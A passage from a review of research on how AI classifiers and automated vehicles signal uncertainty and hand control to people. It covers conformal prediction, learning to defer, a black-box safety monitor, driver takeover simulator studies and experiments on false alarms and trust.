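| ECE | 0.448 | 0.035 |
| Accuracy on scored pixels | 54.0% | 98.5% |
| Share of all pixels labelled | 6.0% | 1.0% |

The last row explains the other two. On real photographs, the program left 99% of the pixels blank. A blank pixel has no confidence value, so it can't raise the ECE, lower the accuracy or set off an alert. The researchers also could score only terrain types that appear in both sets of labels. The 98.5% accuracy therefore comes from about 218,000 pixels, or 0.3% of the real test images.

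In selective prediction, somebody receives the cases that the machine declines, but here nobody does, as with the flooded houses that a mapping program never outlines. The operator sees a camera picture with a few labels, nearly all of them right. If a beam lies across the robot's path in an unlabelled area, an operator who has learned to trust the labels may take a missing one to mean that nothing is there.

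Monitoring how much of each picture is labelled would reveal the problem without correct answers to compare against. Argüello Ron and colleagues recommend rejecting the output and falling back on something else when that share collapses. Someone still has to decide what share is normal, since 6% is already very low.

Fitting a temperature on simulated images cut BCPNN's expected calibration error (ECE) on real photographs from 0.403 to 0.067 but raised YOLOv8m-seg's from 0.035 to 0.642. YOLOv8m-seg had been overconfident in simulation, so the fitted temperature lowered its confidence to an average of about 34% on real pixels that it nearly always labelled correctly. A handover threshold of 50% would then have sent most of those pixels to the operator.

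Conformal prediction did little better. BCPNN put almost all its probability on one class so often that the standard method returned all five possible classes for every patch. An operator would have to check every patch. A variant called *adaptive conformal inference* adjusts its sets of classes according to whether earlier sets contained the right one. With a target of 90%, its sets contained the right class 90.7% of the time, but they averaged 3.5 classes, so at least 63% of them must have held more than one. The variant also needs the right answer soon after each prediction, which a robot in a collapsed building is unlikely to get.

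### Switching rules when the data change

Learning to defer, which sends each case to the model or a person, whichever is more likely to be right, relies on estimates that may fail under distribution shift. In *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, Pearson, Alves and colleagues (2026) propose using it only for cases that resemble the training data and sending all others straight to a person.

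The switch uses a form of conformal prediction based on density, meaning how common similar cases were in training. The system compares each bank account application separately with past fraudulent and past honest applications. If the application is too unusual for both groups, the prediction set is empty, which signals an unfamiliar case. A set with both classes signals an ambiguous case. In the satellite tests, uncertainty was indicated by a set with many classes.

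Pearson's 2024 thesis, an earlier version of the work, tested this on a synthetic copy of real bank data. A first model flagged about 29,000 applications as suspicious, of which 12% were fraudulent. Pearson then added random noise to a fifth of the test cases. On those cases, the strongest noise raised the classifier's ECE from 5.6% to 36.2% and made its ranking of fraud no better than chance. Lehmann and colleagues found a similar effect for cloud.

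The table gives the average cost per 100 applications when five simulated analysts handle 40% of them. A missed fraud costs 1 and a wrongly refused honest customer costs 0.056.

| Rule | Low noise | Medium noise | High noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching between rules | 5.18 | 5.25 | 4.83 |
| Learning to defer only | 5.55 | 5.84 | 5.89 |
| Handing over unfamiliar cases only | 5.39 | 5.71 | 5.75 |
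| Random choice | 5.70 | 6.04 | 6.08 |

Switching performed best under the strongest noise, probably because badly scrambled applications are easy to recognise. Across a wider set of scenarios, learning to defer usually performed best when noise was mild and analysts took at least 40% of cases, while handing over the unfamiliar cases usually performed best when noise was medium or high. These results support having both rules available.

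The analysts' advantage comes partly from the experiment's design. They were simulated with formulas that had set error rates, and Pearson notes that noise affected the classifier more than the analysts. The strongest noise replaced about half of the categorical entries in an application with other values, and a real analyst might do no better than the classifier on such a form. Random noise also makes a case look strange, even though fraudsters try to look ordinary.

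*Learning to Defer with an Uncertain Rejector via Conformal Prediction* points out that a badly fitted rule for routing cases can undermine the whole system, and proposes measuring the uncertainty of the routing decision itself.

### A monitor for any classifier

*Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2026) describes SPROUT, a program that wraps around an existing classifier and either passes on its answer or rejects it. SPROUT works without access to the classifier's internals. It computes up to nine kinds of uncertainty measure, including confidence, entropy, distance from past data and agreement with other classifiers. A second model, trained on the past mistakes of many classifiers, combines these measures to decide whether to reject the answer.

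SHRUG-FM, the flood-mapping system, learned from failures on the same datasets that supplied its test images. SPROUT had a harder test. For tabular data, its second model learned from 26 datasets on subjects such as network attacks and failing hard disks, and the researchers tested it on five others. SPROUT's individual measures still had labelled examples from each new dataset.

SPROUT did best with a simple classifier that looked for network attacks and was wrong 22.6% of the time. It rejected almost exactly those errors. For one image network that recognises food, errors that reached the user fell from 16.7% of all cases to 3.3%. The benefit was small for pictures of flowers and facial expressions. With one network on another set of attack data, SPROUT rejected about as many answers as there were errors, but many of the rejected answers were correct and many errors reached the user.

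Most of the useful information came from outside the classifier. For tables of data, comparisons with other classifiers accounted for 87% of the weight in SPROUT's decisions, and the classifier's own confidence and entropy for only 6%. For images, the shares were 59% and 33%. This fits the satellite studies' suggestion that outside signals might help where confidence fails. But if the other classifiers are more accurate than the one they check, an engineer could use them instead. Such a gap in accuracy may explain why SPROUT did so well with a weak classifier.

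The comparisons also make classification four to five times slower, which matters little for a bank but could use up the time a driver has to take over. These tests don't send the rejected cases to a person, so the results show how many errors SPROUT stops but not how many a person corrects.

### Language models and requests for help

A language model uses a softmax to assign probabilities to possible next pieces of text, but these probabilities reflect uncertainty about wording as well as facts. For example, a model may split probability between starting an answer with "The" and starting it with "It", even when both lead to the same answer. A user can instead prompt the model to state its confidence in words or as a percentage, but that statement is also generated text and is not guaranteed to match how often the model is right.

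Moghaddam and Alipour (2026), in *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, review 50 works on people and AI working together. They report that language models in use rarely express doubt unless prompted, and are strongly overconfident when asked to state their confidence. In experiments, such statements led people to rely on the models more and make more errors.

Moving the threshold can compensate for a model's overconfidence, but a trigger would not work if the model gave nearly the same percentage every time, like the classifier that assigns 90% to every patch.

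An *agent*, a system that carries out a task over many steps, hands over control by asking for help. Testers need to know whether it asks on the tasks it would otherwise fail. Suppose an agent would fail 30 of 100 tasks and asks for help on 20, including 12 it would have failed. It catches 40% of its failures, raises 8 false alarms, and gives no alert for the other 18 failures. To get these figures, testers also have to run the tasks without allowing requests, because once a person has helped, they can't see how the agent would have done alone.

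In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) distinguish ambiguous instructions from tasks that a robot can't perform. The robot can resolve an ambiguous instruction by asking the user a question, but a person needs to take over the movement when the robot can't perform the task. In simulation and on real robots, their calibrated system needed fewer burdensome interventions than uncalibrated ones.

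### What recorded answers leave out

A replay reuses recorded human answers, so it assumes people would answer the same way whichever rule sent them the case. But the doctors in the ultrasound study diagnosed both easy and hard patients, and no uncertainty alert had sent those patients to them. Under the rule that saved 75% of their time, they would see mainly the hardest quarter. A day of only difficult scans might tire them, or it might keep them more alert than a day of mostly obvious ones.

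Small changes in the doctors' performance could matter a lot. With one patient in four referred, every 10 percentage points of extra error on those patients adds 2.5 points to the combined error rate. The total gain on unfamiliar devices was about 4% in F1, which is a different measure but similar in size.

The alert could also change the answer, because a radiologist who knows that the system was unsure may look longer or recall more women to be safe. Recorded answers were also given without a deadline set by the machine or a queue of other alerts. This omission may matter little for an ultrasound scan that can wait a few hours, but it is serious for a robot or a car that is still moving.

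A system's calibration may also change once people act on its output. *Conformal prediction and people* (2024) discusses an experiment in which people made decisions using prediction sets that the researchers had calibrated beforehand. Because people's decisions depend on what the system shows them, new data can drift away from the calibration data, and the right answers often arrive too late to correct for the drift.

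Experiments in which people and AI actually worked together have given less favourable results than the ultrasound replay. Moghaddam and Alipour cite an analysis of 106 such experiments, covering many kinds of collaboration. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks.

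## Simulator experiments on drivers and pilots taking over

Since at least the early 2000s, researchers have used flight and driving simulators to test whether people do better when they can see how sure a system is. In a simulator, unlike in a replay of recorded answers, the person has something else to do, the situation develops while they think, and a late or clumsy response has visible consequences.

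McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, gave 30 instructor pilots an aid for detecting and handling ice that forms on an aircraft in flight. Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half saw continual updates of its confidence. The pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work, perhaps because they had seen that the aid's confidence was low and knew its advice might be wrong.

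The aid advised pilots while they flew the aircraft. The driver of a car that steers itself has a harder job, because they must notice the signal while doing something else and then start driving.

### A questioning face and seven bars

Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, tested a simple signal. Their drivers did other tasks while a simulated car drove itself with either high or low reliability. Only one of the two groups saw a symbol when the automation was uncertain. Hopkins (2019), in *Human Automation Coordination*, a thesis reviewing this research, describes the symbol as a cartoon face with a questioning look. It appeared on the dashboard three seconds before an unclear situation, such as a car ahead straddling two lanes. No takeover request followed, so the drivers had to decide for themselves whether to act.

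The main measure was *time to collision*, the distance to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is closing on it. A car 40 metres from a stopped lorry and approaching at 20 metres per second has a time to collision of two seconds. The lowest value during an event shows how close the driver came to a crash, and it was 1.1 seconds longer on average with the symbol. The drivers who saw the symbol also had better *situation awareness*, an understanding of what is happening around the car and what is likely to happen next.

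In the same year, Helldin, Falkman and colleagues tested a continuous display with 59 drivers in simulated snow. Seven bars in the instrument panel emptied as visibility fell, and a red mark showed the level below which the car's performance was no longer guaranteed. Drivers with the bars spent more time looking away from the road than drivers without them, but took over faster.

Trust rose in the experiment with the face and fell in the one with the bars. Neither result is good or bad in itself, because a display that works well should raise trust in some conditions and lower it in others. An average over a whole drive can hide both changes.

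Their findings on attention also differ, since Beller's drivers paid more attention to the road in critical situations. Hopkins offers two possible reasons. Helldin's car controlled both steering and speed, while Beller's controlled only speed. The bars also gave much earlier notice than the face, which appeared three seconds ahead, so drivers may have felt safe looking away for longer.

### A heartbeat in the fog

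In *Automation Transparency*, Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2019) measured attention, trust, effort and driving together. Their 34 drivers sat in a mock-up Land Rover that drove itself along a motorway at 70 mph for 20 minutes while they searched for targets on a tablet. One group had an animated heart in the instrument panel, with its rate shown as a number. The rate rose as the fog thickened, from 50 beats per minute when visibility was more than a kilometre to 140 when it was less than about 91 metres. The panel flashed red for half a second at each increase.

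The car failed only once, because frequent failures would have been unrealistic. After 40 seconds in the thickest fog, both groups received an audible and visual takeover request, seven seconds before the car would hit a stopped vehicle. Another car was passing on the right, so swerving without looking was dangerous.

| Average after the takeover request | With heartbeat | Without heartbeat | Statistically significant? |
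|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum time to collision | 2.77 s | 1.64 s | Yes |
| Strongest sideways acceleration | 1.64 m/s² | 2.45 m/s² | Yes |
| Time to first steering or pedal input | 2.09 s | 2.36 s | No |

Drivers with the heartbeat therefore kept a larger margin and swerved less sharply, but did not clearly react sooner. The published test statistics imply a 95% interval of about 0.1 to 2.1 seconds for the gain in minimum time to collision, so the benefit could be anywhere from trivial to very large.

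The distances suggest why reaction time mattered so little. At 70 mph a car covers about 219 metres in seven seconds, but drivers could see only 91 metres. If the fog stayed as thick and the car kept its speed, the stopped vehicle came into view only about three seconds before impact. By then the average driver in each group had touched the controls, so that first input was a response to the request, not to the obstacle. The difference between the groups probably came from how much they already knew about the road.

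The eye-tracking data support this. When the fog thickened, drivers with the heartbeat display shifted about 22 percentage points of their viewing time from the tablet to the road. The other group's attention did not change significantly. Midway through the drive, the researchers froze the simulation, blanked the screens and asked about the surrounding traffic. The heartbeat group gave more correct answers. Their trust also rose and fell with visibility, while the trust of drivers without the display did not. In Lee and See's terms, the display improved the resolution and temporal specificity of drivers' trust.

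Drivers could see the fog through the windscreen if they looked up, so the display mainly prompted them to look up rather than giving them new information. This is useful when the cause of the uncertainty is visible, but may be less useful when a network's uncertainty has a cause that drivers cannot see.

The display also took up drivers' attention. They spent about 12% of their looking time on it before the takeover request, and they solved fewer search tasks than drivers without it, even in clear weather. They also reported more effort and particularly disliked having to keep checking the display for changes. Kunze and colleagues doubt that people would keep checking for months in a car that nearly always drives well.

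### Continuous displays and single requests

Both of those groups received a takeover request, so the experiment measured what a display adds to a request. Hopkins compared a takeover request with a display, using 36 drivers who had never used such automation. Each driver made two drives without any signal and two with one. For 19 drivers, the signal was a takeover request six seconds before the car's steering failed. The other 17 had a seven-bar display copied from Helldin's, which lost bars in steps, starting 26 seconds before the failure. Six seconds before the failure, the display turned orange and sounded the same beep as the takeover request.

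Some failures were predictable, as when the car approached an intersection and followed the edge line into a turning lane. Others had no visible cause. The table shows how many drivers took over before the failure began:

| Signal | Predictable failure, without → with signal | Unpredictable failure, without → with signal |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover request | 5% → 37% | 0% → 41% |
| Seven-bar display | 18% → 94% | 0% → 82% |

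Drivers put their hands on the wheel at about the same time with either signal, probably because both included a beep. Drivers with the bars then took control about two seconds sooner than drivers with the request. They also steered more smoothly, but only at predictable failures, where they could see from the road why the bars were falling. Trust and tablet use did not differ significantly between the two signals.

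Hopkins points out that the comparison was unfair because a failure followed every time the bars fell. One group effectively had 26 seconds of warning and the other had six. The result may therefore show the value of an earlier warning rather than a continuous one.

A car can also give early notice without a permanent display. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond mere take-over requests*, tested a *monitoring request*, which asks the driver to watch the road but not yet to take control. Their simulated car issued one by voice 12 seconds before each zebra crossing. If pedestrians stepped out, a takeover request followed with five seconds left. The participants, who were playing games on a tablet, also completed a drive with only the takeover request.

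With the monitoring request, the 38 drivers in the analysis had their hands on the wheel three seconds earlier and braked 0.44 seconds earlier. Under hard braking, those 0.44 seconds are enough to slow the car by another 13 km/h. The minimum time to collision rose from 2.56 to 2.83 seconds. Drivers also reported less workload, and 31 of the 38 preferred the system with the request. Between crossings, they looked at the road about 17% of the time, no more than without the request, so the benefit did not depend on constant checking. They braked unnecessarily once in 114 passes through crossings without pedestrians.

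The weakness appeared on the final drive, when drivers received the monitoring request but no takeover request. Three hit the pedestrians even though their eyes were on the road and their hands were on the wheel, and said afterwards that they had been relying on the takeover request. Most of the others braked in time, but later and harder than when they had received both requests.

These results suggest a trade-off between preparation time and attention. A continuous display gives drivers time to build up a picture of the road, but they have to keep looking at it. A single takeover request requires no attention until it sounds, but then leaves only a few seconds to understand the situation and respond. Monitoring requests seem to give drivers much of the preparation time while demanding little attention, at least over three short drives. None of these experiments compared all three formats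 with the same amount of warning, so they can't separate the effect of the format from the effect of the lead time.

### Signals that need fewer glances

Other designs are meant to take up less of the driver's attention, some by simplifying the display. Hopkins describes a head-up display by Stockert, Richardson and Lienkamp (2015) that showed system confidence as a bar, using only green, yellow and red. With it, drivers braked an average of four seconds sooner when the automation failed. Kraft and colleagues (2018) found that drivers preferred a head-up display with six separate indicators to a simpler one, but spent significantly more time looking at it.

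Drivers can notice sound and vibration without looking at a display. In *Using Human–Machine Interfaces to Convey Feedback in Automated Driving*, Shull compared no feedback with three-stage feedback about the car's confidence, given either in pictures alone or in pictures with sound. Pictures with sound seemed to give the best takeovers. Experiments for the US road safety agency, NHTSA, likewise found that the most effective takeover requests included a nonvisual component. De Winter, Wersing and colleagues worked on a vibrating display that indicates nearby events and how uncertain the car is about their locations.

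A single uncertainty value for the whole car can also mislead drivers. Steering may be uncertain because the lane markings have worn away, while the car can still keep a safe distance from the car ahead. Drivers who can't tell which function is affected may lose trust in both. In *Augmented Reality Displays for Communicating Uncertainty Information in Automated Driving*, Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2018) therefore designed separate overlays for steering and speed, which would appear on the windscreen as if they lay on the road.

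The researchers asked 46 people to sort pictures of these overlays by urgency, using 11 visual features such as size, transparency and flashing. They asked about urgency because people in a pilot study had struggled with the words "uncertainty" and "reliability". Colour produced the most consistent order for both functions. The experiment shows which signals people can read, but nobody drove in it, so it doesn't show whether separate signals lead to better takeovers.

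### Takeover time and lead time

How early any of these signals must come depends on how long people take to regain control. Liang, Calvert and van Lint reviewed 100 articles on this in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2026). They define takeover time as the interval from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. It averaged 2.72 seconds across the studies that Zhang, de Winter and colleagues had pooled, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Traffic is one reason for the spread. In one experiment, young drivers needed 2.6 seconds on a quiet road and 3.5 seconds on a crowded one.

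A lead time based on the average response time would be too short for many slower drivers. Drivers also make their first input well before they understand the situation. Lu and colleagues cite one experiment in which nearly all drivers crashed with a lead time of two seconds, and another in which situation awareness kept improving with up to 20 seconds of preparation.

In their review, Liang and colleagues conclude that takeover outcomes improve as the lead time exceeds what the driver needs, but get worse when it becomes unnecessarily long. Drivers may lose alertness again or take a very early request for a false alarm. They propose that the car predict each driver's takeover time and add a buffer, but this approach still needs testing.

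Simulators may also give the wrong absolute response times. Liang and colleagues calculate an average response time of only 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers in real cars, reported by four manufacturers. Many of these drivers were presumably test drivers already watching the road, so the figure is weak evidence of how quickly somebody absorbed in a game would respond. But *Do you trust me?* (Britten, Johns and colleagues, 2023) also cites a comparison in which drivers responded faster in real traffic than in a simulator.

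One experiment used a real car on a test track, which an experimenter secretly drove from the back seat. After about two hours of apparently automated driving on public roads, the car came upon a cardboard box and braked or swerved around it. Only two of 34 participants intervened, though about a third reached for the wheel. Not intervening was the right choice because the car dealt with the box itself. The experiment can't show how many participants would have intervened if the car had kept driving towards the box.

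### Trust after failures and with repeated use

Drivers might not need a display if experience taught them when to be careful. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, tested how long such a lesson lasts. Their 40 drivers could watch videos while a simulated car drove on a motorway. In the last of three drives, the car twice swerved strongly into the next lane for about 20 seconds. A voice asked for a trust rating eight times during the drive.

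Trust fell by about a third after the first swerve, whether the swerve came early or late in the drive. Trust was already rising again ten seconds after the second swerve ended, and it recovered fully. Drivers also watched the road more during the failure, then returned to their earlier level. Ebinger and colleagues regard this as sensible adjustment to a car that works again, but nobody had repaired the car. If trust returns in minutes, a driver may be no better prepared for the next failure than for the first.

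Earlier in the same experiment, drivers had adapted well without any display. When the car drifted slightly towards the lane markings in heavy rain, their average trust was 3.8 out of 7, against 5.7 in sunshine. They also took over more than twice as often and looked at the video less. In Kunze's experiment, drivers without a heartbeat display did not adjust their trust to the fog. One likely reason is that the car kept driving smoothly in the fog but visibly wandered in the rain. Ebinger's drivers also believed that half their payment depended on how well they drove in the rain. A display may therefore help most when drivers cannot yet tell from the car's behaviour that anything is wrong.

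Most of these experiments lasted an hour or two, too short to test how people respond once a display becomes familiar. Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction*, had 50 people watch videos of real drives every morning and evening for three days. Coloured overlays marked the vehicles and people the software detected, and icons showed its prediction of whether each pedestrian would cross. Participants' trust and feeling of safety rose over the three days, although they had mixed reactions to unstable detections and predictions. They were passengers who never had to act, so the rise in trust is not evidence that they got better at judging the software.

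In a month-long study with a real car, IIHS, an American road safety institute, observed 14 people who were new to Tesla's Autopilot, which steers but requires the driver to pay attention. They learned to respond faster to its attention reminders, but they also learned how long they could do something else between reminders.

### Signals that were accurate by design

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers decided when the system would signal uncertainty. The table shows what controlled the signal in each experiment.

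| Experiment | What the signal followed | Did it come from a real classifier? |
|---|---|---|
| McGuirl and Sarter | The stated confidence of an aid based on a neural network | Unclear |
| Beller and colleagues | Unclear traffic situations built into the drive | No |
| Helldin and colleagues | Visibility in simulated snow | No |
| Kunze and colleagues, heartbeat | Visibility in simulated fog | No |
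| Hopkins | Time left until a scripted failure | No |
| Lu and colleagues | Distance to a crossing, then the appearance of pedestrians | No |
| De Winter and Wersing | A simulated loss of sensor quality | No |
| Jansen and colleagues | The output of real vision software on recorded video | Yes, but nobody took over |

This method gives everyone in a group the same signal at the same moment, so researchers can attribute a difference in driving to the display. But the results show how people respond to an accurate signal, not whether a car could produce one.

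The simulator set both the fog and the heartbeat display, so the display always matched the fog. A real car would have to estimate its uncertainty from its sensors, and fog might wrongly lower that estimate, as simulated cloud lowered the smoke classifier's average uncertainty. A heartbeat based on such an estimate might have slowed as the fog thickened. Drivers who had the display adjusted both their trust and their gaze to it, so a slow heartbeat could well have kept their attention on the tablet until the takeover request, if one came at all.

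Hopkins's bars had a different advantage, because the time of each failure was known in advance. They began to fall 26 seconds before every failure, even when nothing on the road explained why. At 50 mph a car travels about 580 metres in that time. Hopkins cites a Tesla manual that gives the range of one forward warning system as 160 metres, or about seven seconds at the same speed. As Hopkins suggests, a map could give 26 seconds' notice of an intersection, but it could not do so for a steering fault without warning signs.

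The findings therefore apply best to hazards that a car can recognise without the network that is about to fail. A visibility sensor could control a heartbeat display, and a map is enough to trigger the monitoring requests at zebra crossings. The findings apply least when the network misreads a scene with high confidence, because the display would then show low uncertainty.

One experiment did vary how well the signal matched the failures. In *An Exploratory Study of Driver Response to Reduced System Confidence Notifications*, Tijerina, Blommer and colleagues (2016) put 34 volunteers on a simulated highway for 32 minutes, with 16 stretches where the car might drift out of its lane. For some drivers every low-confidence notice preceded a real drift, while for others many were false alarms. Drivers were least likely to take over before a drift when the match was poor and they could not see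 what was causing the problem. Some of them also responded later.

Even there, the mismatch was scripted. Real errors tend to cluster in particular conditions, such as haze or an unfamiliar kind of road, and drivers might learn to recognise some of those conditions but not others. Researchers could test this by running the simulator's camera view through a working perception network and letting the network's uncertainty score control the display, even when it fails to flag an error.

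## Experiments on how people respond to alarms and confidence scores

Most of the driving simulator experiments used a signal that was always right. In other experiments, researchers deliberately add false alarms and misses and measure how these errors affect compliance (acting on alarms) and reliance (leaving the system alone while it is silent).

### False alarms and misses

Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007), gave 24 student pilots two tasks at once. The pilots used a joystick to keep a drifting cursor inside a rectangle, as a stand-in for flying. They also monitored a traffic display in the corner of the screen, where a new aircraft appeared every ten seconds, and clicked on any that would pass within three miles. An alert warned them of these conflicts, but it was right only about 75% of the time.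 For twelve pilots, it produced as many misses as false alarms. For the other twelve, the researchers lowered the alert's threshold, so it missed fewer conflicts but raised more false alarms.

| Per 80 aircraft | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | 10 | 4 |
| False alarms | 10 | 16 |
| Share of alerts that were false | 22% | about 30% |
| Pilots' sensitivity (d′) | 1.89 | 3.38 |
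| Tracking error | 273.7 | 244.7 |

Sensitivity (d′) measures how well a person distinguishes conflicts from harmless traffic, regardless of how readily they say "conflict". Someone who is guessing has a d′ of zero. For a person with no bias toward either answer, the two values in the table correspond to being right about 83% and 95% of the time.

Pilots with the lower threshold were also about 11% better at keeping the cursor on target. This fits the idea of reliance, since with fewer misses to worry about, they could take their eyes off the traffic display. According to the paper's abstract, compliance fell as false alarms increased, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. Pilots responded more slowly only in some conditions, such as when the tracking task was easy, and then by about a second. With a simple on-off alert, they responded faster to true alarms. This is less surprising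 given that the share of alerts that were false hardly changed, as the third row of the table shows.

The large gain in d′ remains partly unexplained. Wickens and Colcombe suggest that slower responses gave each conflict more time to become obvious. The two groups also took part in separate experiments with twelve pilots each, so differences between the pilots could account for some of the gain.

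Other experiments separate the effects of false alarms and misses more clearly. Schuler's *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (2024) describes one by Dixon and Wickens in which people flew simulated missions while an alarm monitored their gauges. The alarm was 67% reliable and made only one kind of error for each group. False alarms mainly hurt people's monitoring of the gauges, and misses mainly hurt their other tasks, as one would expect if compliance and reliance were separate. A year after that experiment, Dixon and colleagues repeated the comparison with alarms that were 60% reliable. Misses again lowered only reliance, but false alarms lowered both compliance and reliance, and people who had the false alarms did worse at tracking than people with no alarm.

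One likely reason is that false alarms are hard to overlook, while people may never learn of a miss. Someone who responds to an alarm and finds the gauge normal may begin to doubt the whole system, including whether the absence of an alarm means that nothing is wrong.

Schuler also pooled data from many such experiments. People more often followed alarms without checking when a larger share of the alarms was true (slope 0.74), and more often accepted silences when a larger share of the silences was correct (slope 0.89). A slope of 1 would mean that behaviour changes point for point with the system's accuracy. People seemed to react more strongly to errors in the system's silences than in its alarms, though that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The finding that people rely less on a system when it makes more of either kind of error has the strongest support of anything in this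 field, but it is still unsettled which kind does more damage.

### Is an aid below 70% reliability worse than none?

A widely repeated rule is that a diagnostic aid must be right at least 70% of the time to be worth having. It comes from Wickens and Dixon, who pooled 35 results from 20 studies in 2007. According to Schuler, they compared people's performance with and without an aid and related the difference to the aid's reliability. Below about 70% reliability, people did worse with the aid than without it. Reliability explained only 41% of the variation in that difference, so a particular aid could easily be an exception.

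Later work also shows that poor aids don't help, but shows less clearly that they do harm. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley tested aids that were 60%, 85% and 96% reliable, and found that all but the 60% aid improved performance. The reliability at which aids start to help is therefore somewhere between 60% and 85%. Dixon and colleagues found clearer evidence of harm in their experiment, where a 60% reliable alarm made tracking worse than no alarm.

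A bad aid does harm only if people keep using it, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed. Wickens and Colcombe cite work in which people kept depending on aids they would have done better to ignore. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which trust grew with experience if the system was at least 70% accurate. If it was less accurate, trust shrank and people went back to using their own judgement.

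A single figure for all aids is also implausible, because an aid's usefulness depends on how accurate the person is without it. An aid that is right 65% of the time can help someone who would otherwise guess, but is of little use to someone who is already right 95% of the time.

The supposed 70% floor also can't be carried over to handovers from a system that seldom fails, because the experiments behind it made hazards common, often close to half of all events. Reliability here means the share of all cases in which the alarm is correctly on or correctly off, so when errors are rare, nearly any trigger scores well. The trigger in the earlier example gave the right signal in 898 of 1,000 cases, or about 90%, even though six out of seven of its alerts were false. A trigger that never sounded would reach 98%, because that system erred in only 2% of cases. The share of alerts that are true is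 a better guide to how people will respond.

### Crying wolf

When most alarms are false, people may start to respond late or not at all, even to true alarms. Psychologists call this the *cry-wolf effect*.

The most informative tests are four laboratory experiments published by Manzey and colleagues in 2014 and reviewed by Schuler. Participants ran a simulated chemical plant, and the share of alarms that were true ranged from 10% to 90% across groups. When participants had no means of checking an alarm, most either followed at least 90% of alarms or ignored at least 90%. Participants ignored nearly all alarms only in groups where half or fewer were true.

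The researchers then let participants check whether an alarm was true. Participants left far fewer alarms unanswered, even when checking took more effort. But when the researchers made the other task harder, participants began ignoring alarms again. So people seem to tolerate many false alarms if they can check each one and have time to do so. An earlier analysis of seven studies by Bliss also found that the chance to check made all-or-nothing responses less common, so the support for this is fairly good, although both findings come from laboratory tasks.

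Ignoring alarms is sometimes the right choice. If missing a real problem is five times as bad as having to answer an alarm, alarms that are true less than 20% of the time aren't worth answering. A more common mistake may be to follow alarms about as often as they are true. If 70% of alarms are true, a person who follows a random 70% of them makes the right choice 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time, compared with 70% for someone who follows every alarm.

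The strength of the effect outside the laboratory is less certain. Wickens and Colcombe cite an unpublished report for the US Federal Aviation Administration on systems that warn air traffic controllers of conflicts. In some of these systems, well over half of the alarms may be false. Manzey's participants started to ignore alarms they could not check when false alarms were in that range. Real hazards are also much rarer than experimental ones, which raises the share of false alarms. The conditions for the effect therefore exist at work, but this does not show that controllers ignore true alarms. Controllers can look at the radar picture before deciding, and being able to check alarms weakened the effect in the laboratory.

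The same reasoning suggests that false alarms do less harm to a flood analyst, who can open the image and check, than to a driver with a few seconds to act. This fits the simulator results of Tijerina and colleagues, in which false notices did the most harm when drivers could not see the cause of the problem.

### The design of the alert

The designer first chooses the alert threshold, and the cockpit experiments support setting it low enough to avoid most misses. Wickens and Colcombe warn against setting it so low that most alerts are false. Dixon and colleagues found the opposite result at 60% reliability, so the support for a low threshold is moderate at best and limited to systems whose alerts are mostly true.

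Half the alerts in the cockpit experiments were spoken ("conflict, conflict") and half lit up the border of the traffic display. With the higher threshold, spoken alerts raised d′ from 1.37 to 2.14 without disturbing the tracking, as one would expect if people can look and listen at the same time. With the lower threshold, which produced more frequent alerts, the advantage in d′ almost disappeared (3.41 against 3.34). Responses to speech were about 0.6 seconds faster, but tracking error was 5% higher, and neither difference was clearly beyond chance. Sound therefore seems best for alerts that are rare enough not to keep interrupting the operator. Vibration might help when both eyes and ears are busy, but these experiments did not test it.

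**Graded alerts.** The student pilots got no benefit from a middle alert level for possible conflicts, shown in amber or spoken as "traffic, traffic". In the experiment with the higher threshold, their tracking error was about 7% greater with three levels than with two, mainly when the alert was visual. A middle level is the simplest way to show someone an uncertainty score, and in theory it should help people decide how urgently to look.

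Earlier results are mixed. Sorkin and colleagues found in 1988 that a four-level alert helped people detect problems when their tracking task was hard, but Wickens and Colcombe found that graded alerts hurt performance under those conditions. The 1988 experiment included about 8,000 trials but only six students. St. John and Manes found that graded information improved performance in a visual search with no second task. The extra level may take time to interpret, which people are more likely to have when they are doing only one task. The evidence for graded alerts is currently weak for busy operators and somewhat better for people who can give the alert their full attention.

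Telling people how often an alarm is right can help them use it better. Schuler reports that in an experiment on identifying friendly and enemy soldiers, participants who knew how often the aid was right relied on it more appropriately. The form of the number matters too. When 48 doctors had to work out how likely a patient with a positive test was to be ill, they succeeded in 10% of cases when given probabilities and 46% when given counts, such as how many of the people who test positive are ill. In Schuler's own experiments, where people also had a tracking task, such information had a smaller effect, making them adjust slightly faster.

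There is little support for adding explanations to alerts as a general remedy. In an experiment that Nizri and colleagues cite, explaining individual predictions made no noticeable difference to how well people's trust matched the system's reliability. Confidence scores did improve the match, but were not enough to improve the joint decisions. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, suggest that explanations help mainly when they are relevant to the task and fit how the user already thinks about it. Their review covers only six studies, few of which measured behaviour after an error.

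### Cues that appear only when trust seems wrong

People can stop noticing a display that is always on. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, tested a cue that appears only when a person seems to trust the machine too much. Participants flew a simulated drone over roads and, at each checkpoint, either let it look for potholes or inspected the picture themselves. The drone was right 90% of the time in good weather. After the sixth checkpoint, a thunderstorm began and the drone's reliability fell to 50%. An on-screen indicator showed this drop to all participants.

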